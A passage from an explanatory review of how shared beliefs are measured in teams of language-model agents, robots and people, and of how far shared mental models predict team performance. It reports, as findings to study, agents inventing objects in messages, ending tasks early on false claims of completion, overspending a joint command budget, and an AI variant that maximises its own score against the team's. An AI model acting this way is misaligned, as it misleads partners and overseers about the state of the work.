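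The explanation is plausible, but the alignment scores don't support it well. Across the four set-ups with dialogue, success fell steadily as belief convergence rose. The alignment gap was also closer to zero with free messages (−0.05) than with costed ones (−0.15), though success was lower with free messages. This may be partly because the program that extracted references searched for simulator identifiers such as "toy_food_1". In a check on 60 messages, it caught 73% of the references that a language model found in costed messages, but only 15% of those in free ones, where agents tended to use ordinary wording such as "the lamp". The agents in the kettle failure used almost only ordinary wording, so that failure barely affects the measures.

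Belief-sensitive messaging has a similar weakness. The score falls when a sender mentions an invented object, such as x in the worked case, as well as when a sender tells a partner something the partner already knows. The negative scores, −0.085 with costed messages and −0.232 with free ones, therefore don't show by themselves that senders preferred to repeat what their partners knew. Agents did keep repeating nearly identical status reports when messages were free, but some of the apparent neglect of the partner's knowledge is invention. In costed messages, 59 of the 169 references to things the sender had actually seen (35%) were new to the receiver, compared with 12% of all references.

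The success rates also need some caution. The paper reports them for 80 tasks, but a rate of 0.706 would mean 56.5 successes, and each task either succeeds or fails. All five rates would fit 51 tasks. The paper also reports p < 0.01 for the fall in success with every model, but Mistral Large's 5-point fall would be a net loss of four tasks in 80, which is too few to reach that level. The fall in conflict is far too large for these doubts to matter, but the fall in success is less certain, at least for Mistral Large.

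Agents can conflict less without coordinating better. An agent can't clash with its partner while it is sending a message, or after it has stopped early because it wrongly thinks the task is done. The silent agents wasted a lot of effort by choosing the same actions, but with 10,000 simulator steps per task, they had steps to spare.

### Knowing of an object and knowing where it is

The observation and belief sets record which things an agent knows of but not where it thinks they are, and nothing is ever removed from them. Observation convergence is therefore closer to subject overlap than to agreement. If both agents see a cup on the table and agent 0 then puts it in the dishwasher, the cup stays in both sets and counts as aligned. Agent 1 now has the same kind of outdated belief that led Lee to enter room 4, and none of the five measures can detect it.

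A simple fix is to log each object with its location and replace the entry when the agent learns a new location. Suppose both agents believe the book is on the shelf, but one believes the cup is on the table and the other believes it is in the dishwasher. Comparing only the objects in their logs gives a score of 1, since both list the same two, while comparing object-location pairs gives 0.33, since they share one of three distinct pairs. Each entry also needs a timestamp so that a late message doesn't overwrite a newer observation.

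Observation convergence can be high even when agents know about different sets of the objects that matter, because rooms and furniture can make up most of the score. In the tests by Szlatincsán and colleagues, which also used PARTNR, an average task had 11.7 rooms, 56.3 pieces of furniture and 5.4 objects. If two agents knew all the rooms and furniture, but each object was known to only one of them, their observation convergence would be 0.93. Scoring the movable objects separately would be better.

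All three models in the dialogue study date from 2024 and were well behind the best by 2026, so their rate of invention is weak evidence about current models. Szlatincsán and colleagues tested two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, and two older Llama models on 1,000 tasks. They did not let the agents talk. In some runs, whenever the agents were in the same room, a program updated both world graphs with the true location and state of every object that either agent knew of. This made the agents' knowledge of objects identical at that moment and ruled out invention.

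For Gemini and DeepSeek, the exchange shortened tasks by 25% and 23% but changed success rates by no more than half a percentage point. Agents that knew what their partner had found spent less time searching, but they rarely completed a task they would otherwise have failed. The success rate of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, but it recovered to 62.3% when the model could also see what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model couldn't tell why objects had suddenly appeared in its graph or moved.

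Because this comparison changes alignment instead of only measuring it, it is stronger evidence of how much matching beliefs help. It does not show whether newer models would still invent objects if they had to put their knowledge into words.

### Where joint work breaks down

In the household tasks, researchers have to reconstruct what each agent knows. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Collaboration Tax* by giving each agent its information at the start. They took 32 kinds of puzzle, most of which a single model can usually solve, and split each puzzle so that neither half was enough to solve it. Two copies of the same model each received one half and exchanged messages until one ended the conversation with an answer. The collaboration tax is a single agent's score with the whole puzzle minus the pair's score.

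A further control gave both halves, still unmerged, to one agent. This shows how much of the loss comes from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions, and how much from having to do it with a partner. The average scores for 11 models, out of 1, were:

| Type of task | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
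| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Pairs lost 44% of the single agent's score on spatial tasks, 24% on relational tasks and 15% on constraint tasks. Between 80% and 86% of the drop appeared only when separate agents each held half of the information. The models could combine the information when working alone but mostly failed to do so in pairs.

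To find out where the conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues clustered 700 descriptions of failures and arranged the clusters into four stages. Each has an example:

- Grounding: agents should state only facts that one of them has. On a street map, an agent swapped rows and columns when it listed its walls, and both agents planned a route around walls that weren't there.
- Querying: agents should ask for what they lack. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked a question. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
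- Integration: agents should set out the combined information before deciding. In a maze, a pair agreed on a first move and stopped after four messages, without ever merging their maps.
- Re-derivation: the partner should rework the answer before accepting it. One agent drew a combined map with a wall across its own route, called that square open, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

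A language model judged whether each stage had taken place. In 67% of failed conversations, at least two stages were missing, and in 22% all four were. Querying was the stage most often missing on its own, in 14% of failures. Integration was never the only one missing. In 13% of failures the judge found all four stages present, so missing stages don't explain every failure.

The judge matched the majority view of four human annotators fairly well on the first three stages, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.67 to 0.73. On re-derivation, kappa was 0.51. The annotators disagreed with each other most about grounding, so automatic counts of invented claims may be unreliable.

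Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts. Agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask a specific question early on, write out the combined information, and recompute the answer before finishing. Together, these instructions recovered 38% of the tax, give or take 14 points. The recovery fell to 10% without the instruction to recompute, but stayed at 36% without the instruction to write out the combined information, even though this integration stage had been the strongest single predictor of the tax in ordinary conversations. So the stage that best predicts the tax may not be the most useful one to fix, though the margins of error are wide.

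The agents in these tasks start with very different beliefs by design, and a pair succeeds by combining the right facts. Agreeing about the walls would raise the street-map pair's belief-convergence score, but the stage labels trace the problem to the message where one agent got its own map wrong.

### When every pair agrees and the team is still inconsistent

Most of the scores described so far compare two agents at a time, and researchers average them for larger teams. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes when this can miss a contradiction. Suppose agents A and B require their deliveries to arrive on the same day, as do B and C, but A and C require theirs to arrive on different days. Any two of these requirements can hold together but all three can't, so checking one pair of agents at a time doesn't reveal the contradiction.

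Heng uses a result from database theory to determine when pairwise checks are enough, which depends on who shares information with whom. If the overlaps form a tree, as when a planner hands over to a coder and the coder to a tester, pieces of information that agree in pairs always fit together as a whole. If the overlaps form a loop, the pieces may agree in pairs but not as a whole. This problem arises when agents compare what they consider *possible*. Once A, B and C each commit to a particular day, comparing the days exposes the contradiction.

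Converting a value through several formats and back to the original can also introduce errors. For example, one agent records a beam's length as 1 metre and passes it on as 1,000 millimetres. A second agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches, and a third converts that back to 1.016 metres. Each step looks reasonable, and only comparing the last figure with the first reveals the error.

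Heng tested this with gpt-6-sol on 40 tasks that involved matching terms between several vocabularies, such as deciding whether "author" in one means the same as "author of paper" in another. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies, their merged answers contained a hidden conflict in 9 tasks, where a chain of matches had made two different terms in one vocabulary equivalent. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no hidden conflicts. Checking the whole network caught all the conflicts that pairwise checks had missed in those 9 tasks, but the repairs also removed some correct matches, and average accuracy (F1) fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

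Heng selected tasks in which a conflict was possible, but conflicts also occurred outside the test. Of 45 public sets of matches that other systems produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained at least one conflict that pairwise checks would miss.

Teammates can also all be wrong because they lack the same fact. Heng proves that if several situations look identical to a team but require different actions, discussion cannot guarantee the right one. With k such situations and no action that suits more than one, the best guaranteed success rate is 1/k. In one test, gpt-6-sol read a log of 60 changes to a setting and had to name the current version. With the last change visible, it was right in all 40 tasks. With that change hidden, three versions were equally possible, and it got between 12 and 17 tasks right, whether it reasoned for longer, voted over several attempts or worked with a second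 agent as a checker. It got all 40 right again when given one sentence naming the current version.

A repeat of this test with other models gives a reason to be suspicious of agreement between copies of a model. In 76 of 80 tasks where the last change was hidden, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before that change, which was always wrong. Two copies with this habit would agree almost every time because they share an assumption, and only a separate accuracy score would reveal this.

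Agents may fail to coordinate even when they share an accurate belief. Heng gave a team of agents a joint limit of 20 commands. All five ordinary teams exceeded it. When the agents could see the live count, four of the five teams still exceeded it, although their median use fell from 70 commands to 29. The overspending stopped when the software enforced the limit by refusing the 21st command or giving each role a fixed quota. These are small samples from a single task, but the agents all had access to the same correct number, and an alignment score based on their logs would have been perfect.

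## Measuring teams that mix people and AI agents

Suppose a search robot takes Lee's place. To compare its beliefs with Dana's, a researcher first needs answers to the same questions from both. The researcher can't read Dana's memory but can ask her the questions. The robot may not be built to answer questions, in which case the researcher has to work out its answers from its log of positions and times.

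That conversion can change the score. If Dana says she left a casualty "near the stairs" and the log records the casualty as 4.2 metres from the stairwell, someone has to decide whether 4.2 metres counts as near. Fixed answers, such as room numbers, mostly avoid this problem. Gaps in the log are harder to convert. If the log has no entry for room 3, the answer could be "not searched" or "don't know". The sensible choice is the reading the robot's planning program uses, because that reading affects what the robot does.

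Matching also runs in two directions. Dana has beliefs about the robot, and the robot may keep a record of what it thinks Dana knows. Suppose a researcher pauses the search and asks, for each room, whether anyone has searched it:

| Room | Truth | Dana's answer | Robot's log | Dana's prediction of the log | Robot's estimate of Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
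| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No | No |

Dana searched room 3 without reporting it, and she knows the robot couldn't see her. The robot searched room 4 and sent a message that Dana didn't hear.

Dana and the robot agree on four rooms out of six (0.67). Dana predicts the robot's log correctly for five rooms (0.83), and the robot estimates Dana's answers correctly for four (0.67). But the robot's estimates are identical to its own log, so it would have scored the same by assuming that Dana's answers always match its log.

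The agreement score counts rooms 3 and 4 equally, although room 4 is the bigger problem. Dana knows that the robot's information about room 3 is out of date and can tell it so, but Dana and the robot each assume that the other agrees about room 4.

### Terms and measures

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest review of this subject. Its framework for a mixed team has four parts: a person, an AI agent, the task environment and a researcher or designer. The person and the agent each form a model of the task and a model of the team, drawing on prior knowledge, the environment, the researcher and each other.

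The researcher belongs in the model because they train the person and may write the agent's entire program. When that program fixes the agent's behaviour, similarity is no longer the right measure, because the person's beliefs about the agent can be checked against what it does. If the robot never opens closed doors, for example, Dana is wrong to expect it to open one.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures were holding the field back. They found no study that measured the mental models of both the human and AI members of a team. Some researchers used "shared mental model" to mean something a single robot has. Others only asked people to rate how well they and the agent understood each other.

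One obstacle described in the review is that an AI agent can't easily complete a rating scale or take part in an interview. Agents built on language models can now do both, but their answers may not match their actions, as the grid-world tests in the previous section showed.

Andrews and colleagues also distinguish a lasting mental model from its current state, much as other researchers distinguish mental models from situation awareness. Two teammates can agree on which rooms have been searched and still draw different conclusions from the next closed door. Most of the experiments below measure states or test the effect of giving people information about an agent.

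### A framework for robots that track people

The most detailed design in the review is one that Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams published in 2017. It stores five kinds of statement about a team, in which "agent" covers people as well as robots:

- what each agent can do and perceive, and what it tends to do
- what each agent currently knows, believes, intends and is doing, along with its workload and fatigue
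- what the team's norms require and permit
- what each activity or piece of equipment needs, and what it achieves
- which role each agent holds, with its goals, duties and place in the chain of command

Rules keep these statements up to date. A robot that sees a teammate somewhere believes the teammate is there. A robot that hears a teammate's statement believes it, because the framework assumes teammates are truthful. If one agent proposes a goal and another accepts it, both believe the second agent has that goal. Rules can also be combined. If robot 2 has orders to follow robot 1, and robot 1 is heading for a triage point, robot 2 can infer that it is going there too and tell a person who asks.

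The robots share one store. When room 7 collapses, the store records the collapse once, along with which people still believe the room is intact. If each robot kept its own model, it would also have to record what every other robot knows.

The framework also uses its record of a person's state to share out work. It would estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech. A score of 85 or more counts as extreme overload. If a medic reached that level while treating a casualty, a robot could take over the medic's reports to the team leader.

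Another example shows why a robot might need to represent a false or incomplete belief. Two triage points each need a medical kit, and each of two robots carries one. Robot 1 is closer to the medic, who is on the way to the second point, and robot 2 is next to the first point. The obvious plan is for robot 1 to meet the medic, but the medic is out of contact. Robot 1 knows that the medic believes robot 2 has a kit, but has no evidence that the medic knows about robot 1's kit, so it predicts that the medic will walk towards robot 2. Robot 1 takes its kit to the first point instead, and robot 2 sets off to meet the medic.

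This works only if the robots are right about what the medic believes. If the medic had noticed robot 1's kit earlier, both robots would hold the same false belief about the medic, and comparing the two robots would show perfect sharedness. Andrews and colleagues object more generally that the framework cannot compare a robot's record of a person's beliefs with what the person actually believes. In 2017 only parts of the framework existed as working software. A team led by Gervits later built it into several robots and reported better performance in a virtual task with a person, but did not elicit that person's mental model.

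### Testing a robot's estimate against the person

Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, used a cooking game to make that comparison. A person and a computer-controlled robot had up to 90 seconds to make soups together in a small kitchen, and they couldn't communicate. The person could see ingredients and dishes only within a half-circle in front of their character. Every 30 seconds, the game paused for the person to answer two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people and analyzed the results of 30, after dropping those who seemed to have ignored the task.

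The researchers built the robot's estimates afterwards by replaying the recorded games. A program first updated the robot's own map of the kitchen from what the robot could see. It then used the parts of that map the person could have seen to update a second map, of the person's beliefs. Mistakes in the first map carry over to the second. In one game, a person put a plate on a counter outside the robot's view, and both maps kept showing the plate in the person's hands.

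Two methods used the second map to predict the person's answers. One applied handwritten logical rules, and the other gave GPT-4 the map and a description of the game. A correct prediction scored 1, and a near miss on a location scored 0.5.

When the robot could see the whole kitchen, the handwritten rules averaged between 55% and 75%. Restricting its view made no significant difference in any of the settings tested. GPT-4 scored higher than the rules with a full view, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the two scored almost the same with a restricted view. GPT-4 therefore seems able to replace the rules in this game, which saves the work of writing them, but the study doesn't show that it predicts people better.

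The study is weak evidence that either method can track *false* beliefs. The predictions matched people's answers about as often as the truth did, so a robot that assumed its partner knew everything would have scored about the same. Kolb and Feigh explain that people usually saw the relevant changes quickly, though they didn't always remember them. A good test needs moments when the person is likely to be wrong for a reason the robot could work out.

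Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built such a test in a simulated house for *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A person leaves the house tidy and returns after a party during which most of the objects were moved. A robot follows the person on a quick walk through the rooms and keeps estimating where the person thinks everything is.

The score is the average distance between where a person believes objects are and where the robot estimates the person believes they are. Objects of the same class are interchangeable, so the score pairs them in whichever way gives the shortest total distance. Suppose the person thinks there are spoons 0 and 3 metres along a wall and a cup at 5 metres. The robot estimates that the person believes the spoons are at 1 and 3 metres and the cup is at 9. The spoons add 1 metre of error and the cup adds 4, so the average error is 5/3,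 or about 1.67 metres per object. The cup accounts for most of the error, which is a reason to report each class separately.

Kolb and colleagues use the same score to compare the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs with the person's actual beliefs, the person's beliefs with the truth, and the robot's own map of the house with the truth. The second comparison shows whether the person had any false beliefs to detect. The third shows whether the robot's error about the person's beliefs may have come from an error in its map. The simulator alone produced errors of up to about 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved, so differences smaller than that mean little.

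The "person" in these measurements was a simulated character with perfect perception. A real person might walk past the cup without noticing it or forget where it was. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but used the distance score only in simulation.

An agent may also need to represent *how* a person decides. In slides titled *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, Walsh and Feigh (2023) describe a program that used people's behaviour in a map-based task to classify them as analytic or as relying on shortcuts. Its error rate was 7.8% for tasks set in Chicago and 19.1% for Houston. The researchers had inferred the correct labels from behaviour and decision accuracy, so these rates measure how well the program reproduced the researchers' classification, which may differ from how people would describe their own strategy.

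### When expectations don't match

A person may expect an AI agent to work for the team when the agent is maximising its own part of the score. Walsh and Feigh created mismatches like this in a later experiment, whose findings they call preliminary. One version of the AI maximised the team's score and the other maximised its own. Some people received accurate instructions about the AI and others didn't, and a quiz checked what they had understood.

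People with an accurate model of the AI but an incomplete understanding of the task scored 12.8% lower than people who understood both, and those with an incomplete understanding of both scored 22.2% lower. Both estimates had a standard error of about 5 points. When the AI ignored the team's score, people took 8.3 seconds longer and made 5.2 more clicks, but the 5.3% fall in score was not statistically significant.

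The two kinds of one-way understanding had different effects. People who understood an AI that ignored the team kept their scores up by working longer and checking more. People who didn't understand an AI that worked for the team made little effort and scored significantly worse than those with two-way understanding. Recording only scores would miss the first group's extra work.

Walsh and Feigh give no sample size for this experiment. They describe the cooperative AI as having a model of the user, but they varied the score it maximised, and an agent can maximise a joint score without representing anything about its partner's beliefs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cooperative design than about matching beliefs.

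Knowing more about the agents didn't always help. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), one person in charge of two AI agents had to place food and a generator in a storm-hit city over 12 tasks. Each agent suggested a location for one of the two items and provided a map that combined flooding with no-go areas.

The 80 participants formed four groups of 20. For half of the participants, the two agents always produced the same map, which was wrong in six tasks. For the other half, the agents processed the data inconsistently, so in six tasks one map was wrong and the other right. Within each half, only one of the two groups learned in advance what to expect from the agents' maps.

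This advance knowledge made no difference to scores when the agents were consistent (p = 0.84), but when the agents were inconsistent, people without it scored higher on average (p < 0.01). These people also took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made them more vigilant, while those with advance knowledge began with an "illusion of understanding". People with advance knowledge reported less effort and mental demand.

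The people with advance knowledge also improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by 1.03 points per task. The others gained 0.57 points per task, which was not significant. Each estimate has a margin of 0.4, so the difference is too small to show that advance knowledge made people learn faster.

The significance tests also have a problem. For decision time with consistent agents, the paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 50.25, but comparing 20 people with 20 others can't produce a statistic above 39 if each person contributes one value. The analysis must have counted several decisions by the same person as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. The difference in average scores may still be real, but it needs a test that treats each person as one case.

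People who knew how the AI agents worked followed their suggestions more often, but they were no better at accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. How often someone follows an agent's advice is therefore a poor measure of whether they understand the agent.

### When a shared file outlives its meaning

When a person and an agent work together for weeks, they may rely on the same written plan but disagree about whether it still applies. Lindley and colleagues define *coordination continuity* as the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together. Their framework separates a durable record, such as a goal or plan, from its current status. For example, a goal may be current or historical, and later work may have upheld or superseded it.

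They draw on three cases. In a scientific team, three members gave an agent different answers to the same question, and the discussions that settled such differences were often missing from the files the agent used. Members of a machine-learning team believed they shared an objective but interpreted it differently, and often didn't find out until the next meeting. In the third case, the researchers' own shared repository, agents consulted the goal files first, but some were out of date. Newer thinking was scattered through 186 meeting transcripts, and conversations with agents weren't added to the shared record.

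Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which collaborators build a basis for action, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. Drift can be harmless, but it matters most at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. Handovers are a typical example. The paper's cases only illustrate the framework, and nobody has yet tested it on new teams.

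An agreement score could also measure whether teammates agree on which plans are still in force. Suppose a person and an agent give matching summaries of five planning files, but the person considers only three of them current and the agent treats all five as current. A test of content alone would give them a perfect score, even though they agree on the status of only three files and the agent may carry out two plans the person considers abandoned.

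### A protocol for one person and one agent

None of these experiments filled every column of the table for Dana and the robot. The procedure below would fill them all without special equipment.

1. **Write the questions.** Start from decisions that either teammate will have to make. Include questions about the task, about what the agent knows and will do, and about what the person knows and will do. Give every question fixed answers, including "don't know".

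2. **Define the agent's record.** Decide which stored values count as beliefs and how to convert them into answers. If the agent is a language model without a suitable store, question a separate copy of it. If it keeps no record of the person's beliefs, report that as missing. A score of zero would wrongly imply that it had guessed and failed.

3. **Plan for disagreement.** Include some events that only one teammate can see, and some messages that don't arrive. Otherwise, as in the cooking game, assuming that the person knows the truth may score as well as tracking their beliefs.

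4. **Take both records at the same moment.** Pause at unpredictable times, save the agent's state, and question the person where the agent can't hear. Ask for specific predictions, such as "Will the robot enter room 4 next?" Andrews and colleagues warn that asking how trustworthy an AI is can itself make people more sceptical. Walsh and Feigh also found that people tend to sort an AI's performance into a few categories, so a general rating may hide what they know about particular cases.

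5. **Calculate the scores separately.** Compare the person's answers with the agent's record, the person's predictions with the agent's record or behaviour, and the agent's estimates with the person's answers. Score both teammates against the truth as well. Report subject overlap beside each agreement score.

6. **Compare the agent's estimates with simple guesses.** One guess is that the person knows the truth, and another is that the person believes whatever the agent does. For Dana, these score 0.83 and 0.67. The robot's estimate also scored 0.67, so it gained nothing from having a separate record of her beliefs.

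7. **Check the answers against actions.** If the agent's record says that room 4 is clear and the agent searches it anyway, find out why before counting the record as a belief. Do the same for the person, who may have misunderstood the question or may be checking the room again on purpose.

8. **Ask about status at handovers.** For any plan or goal that both teammates use, ask each whether it is still in force and what has replaced it.

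9. **Report the mismatches that neither teammate knows about.** These are the cases, like room 4, where the two disagree and each expects the other to agree. In the example there is one in six questions. Treat each pair as one case in any statistical test, however many questions it answers.

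## Testing whether shared beliefs predict team success

A high agreement score for Dana and the robot doesn't guarantee that they will clear the floor quickly. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* sets out the theory that teammates whose models match can anticipate one another, so they should coordinate better and their team should then perform better. Researchers have mostly tested this by measuring sharedness in a few dozen human teams and correlating it with how well those teams worked together or performed. They usually find a positive but modest correlation. Showing that the matching beliefs caused the success is much harder.

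### Student pilots, soldiers and air traffic controllers

The best-known early test is *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu et al., 2000), which studied 56 pairs of students in a flight-combat simulation. Partners whose pairwise ratings of the task or the team matched closely tended to work together better and perform better on later missions. The study reported that team process fully mediated the link between sharedness and performance, meaning the link was no longer detectable once the analysis controlled for how well the pairs worked together.

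The correlations seem to have been small. Lim and Klein note that the direct link between similarity and performance in this study was not significant. A 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus includes a 56-team study that appears to be the same one, with correlations of 0.17 for process and 0.14 for performance. These may be averages over the task and team models. With 56 teams, a single correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant.

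Lim and Klein tested 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant. The army had assigned conscripts to teams at random and given them all the same training. The soldiers completed their ratings ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, each team carried out six tasks in the jungle, such as laying an ambush, and assessors rated its efficiency and the quality of its work from 1 to 7.

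Average similarity was only 0.20, so two soldiers' networks typically shared a fifth of their links. Taskwork similarity correlated with performance at 0.29 and teamwork similarity at 0.21. The standard deviation of taskwork similarity was 0.04, and in the paper's main analysis a team one standard deviation above average scored about a third of a point higher on the seven-point scale (8.33 × 0.04 = 0.33).

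Studies disagree about which kind of model matters. Lim and Klein describe a 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues in which similarity between teammates' taskwork models was associated with better process and performance, but similarity between their teamwork models was not. Mathieu and others found the same pattern for team effectiveness among 422 air traffic controllers in 43 Navy teams. Collective efficacy, a team's confidence in its own ability, mediated the link between similar task models and effectiveness.

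Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared two kinds of mental model among 306 controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Agreement on neither kind had a significant linear link with safety or efficiency. But the two kinds interacted: the effect of agreement on one depended on the level of agreement on the other. The Navy study also found an interaction, between task and team models, which makes it less likely that the airport result was due to chance.

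The lack of a linear link at the airports is weak evidence against the theory. If the true correlation were 0.29, a study of 47 teams would fail to find it about half the time. A study needs roughly 90 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

### Accuracy against similarity

Teams might perform better because their members' beliefs are similar or because those beliefs are accurate. Edwards and colleagues (2006), in *Relationships among team ability composition, team mental models, and team performance*, compared these explanations in 83 pairs who spent two weeks learning a complex skill. Accuracy and similarity were related, but accuracy predicted performance better. Accuracy, unlike similarity, also partly explained why more able pairs performed better.

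Lim and Klein's soldiers seem at first to support this, since taskwork accuracy correlated with performance at 0.42 and similarity at only 0.29. But accuracy and similarity also correlated with each other at 0.57, so they have to be analysed together. The answer then depends on whether the analysis allows for the three battalions the teams came from:

| Link with performance | Taskwork similarity | Taskwork accuracy |
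|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Both together | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Both together, allowing for battalion | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The first row gives correlations. The other two give the change in performance, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure. The middle row is calculated from the published correlations, and the last is the paper's own result.

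The last row is the fairest comparison because each battalion had its own commander, trainers and assessors. A battalion with better trainers could have produced both more accurate models and better teams, which would exaggerate accuracy's importance in the middle row. However, the 0.19 for accuracy is uncertain. Lim and Klein used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. With the more common two-sided tests, only the 0.32 for taskwork similarity would be significant, and neither teamwork measure would be.

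Pooling studies doesn't clearly show whether similarity or accuracy is the better predictor either. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also published a larger meta-analysis in 2010, covering 65 studies of team cognition. Similarity correlated at 0.30 with performance and 0.33 with process, while accuracy correlated at 0.34 with performance and 0.32 with process. If researchers measure only one of the two, they can't tell which is responsible for a link with performance.

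### What the 23-study meta-analysis found

For its meta-analysis of measurement methods, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus started with 225 candidate studies and kept the 23 that measured similarity between teammates and reported enough data. The main results were:

| Outcome | Samples | Teams | Average correlation | Corrected correlation | Likely range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 19 | 1,363 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
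| Team process | 17 | 1,238 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.50 |

Unreliable measures weaken correlations, so the corrected figure estimates what the correlation would be if researchers measured both variables without error. The likely range should contain about 80% of the true correlations in different settings. The range for process includes zero, so in some kinds of team, or with some measures, teams with more closely shared beliefs may not work together any better.

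Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other can account for. A correlation of 0.33 therefore accounts for 11% of the variance in performance between teams. The other 89% is related to other factors, such as skill, equipment and luck. If we split teams at the median on both measures, about 61% of the high-sharedness teams would be in the better-performing half, compared with 39% of the low-sharedness teams. Real measures are imperfect, so anyone using one should expect a correlation closer to the uncorrected 0.29, which accounts for 8% of the variance.

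That is still useful for deciding which teams to train, but far too weak to predict how one particular team will do.

### Why questionnaires predicted performance but not process

The method of measurement mattered much more for process than for performance. Each cell below gives the corrected correlation, with the numbers of samples and teams in brackets:

| Elicitation method | Link with process | Link with performance |
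|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings | 0.27 (6 samples, 271 teams) | 0.23 (9 samples, 483 teams) |
| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3 samples, 208 teams) | 0.31 (6 samples, 411 teams) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5 samples, 302 teams) | 0.39 (6 samples, 566 teams) |
| Members' own descriptions | 0.29, uncorrected (1 sample, 20 teams) | 0.56 (2 samples, 47 teams) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus explain the results in the first column by arguing that rating scales cannot capture how members' knowledge is structured. Coordination is itself structured because it depends on who does what, in what order, and in response to which event.

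This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The five questionnaire samples varied so much that the true average correlation could easily lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, a range that includes the result for pairwise ratings. The paper cites non-overlapping 90% confidence intervals as evidence that the methods differ, but those intervals seem to be mislabelled. They match the estimated spread of true correlations between settings, which is why the interval for pairwise ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, too narrow for a confidence interval based on six samples. The authors also warn against drawing fine distinctions between methods from so few studies.

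The 65-study analysis found a smaller gap. Agreement correlated with process at 0.33 when researchers measured structure and at 0.20 when they used rating scales, though the second figure comes from only three samples. Structural measures are probably better for studying process, but questionnaires may also predict it.

The rating-scale questionnaires' strong link with performance may partly reflect how researchers measured performance. In the 65-study analysis, questionnaire measures of similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.44 with people's judgements of performance but only 0.23 with objective results, such as simulation scores. For structural measures, the figures were 0.32 and 0.29. One possible reason is that judges rate teammates higher just because they see them agree. Judges may also notice good work that doesn't show in the final score because of luck or outside events.

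### Later meta-analyses and studies

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus updated the 65-study analysis with three colleagues in 2017, bringing it to 128 studies. The updated analysis compares shared mental models, including their accuracy, with transactive memory (knowing who knows what):

| Type of team cognition | Performance, 2010 | Performance, 2017 | Process, 2010 | Process, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
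| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In 2010, knowing who knows what predicted team performance better than having similar or accurate mental models did, but by 2017 the reverse was true. The 2017 paper suggests that this is because modern teams are more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common understanding of the task. It does not test this explanation directly, and the change may instead have come from newer studies using different tasks or measures.

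The paper's counts also need checking. Its table lists the number of samples for each of the two types, but its text swaps them. It reports 4,943 teams in total but 7,775 in the overall analysis of performance. Either the total is wrong or the analysis counts some teams more than once. Double counting would make the results less precise than they look.

*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, 2021) examined when team cognition matters most. Its average correlation with performance was 0.35, but this ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the team's circumstances. The correlation was highest in teams whose members came from different social categories, and nearly as high (0.41) in teams that depended heavily on people outside the team. Niler also worked on the 2017 analysis, and both report 0.35 from 107 samples, so they probably share most of their data, and the 2021 average does not independently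 confirm the earlier one.

For comparison, *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) lists a pooled correlation of 0.42 between performance and information sharing, which is a behavior rather than a belief. Research has also spread to virtual teams, the subject of a systematic review, *Understanding Shared Mental Models in Virtual Teams* (2025).

Pooled correlations between shared mental models and performance have stayed between about 0.3 and 0.4. The ranking of shared mental models and transactive memory as predictors of performance has been much less stable, so it is a poor basis for a manager to choose between them.

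### Does agreement cause success?

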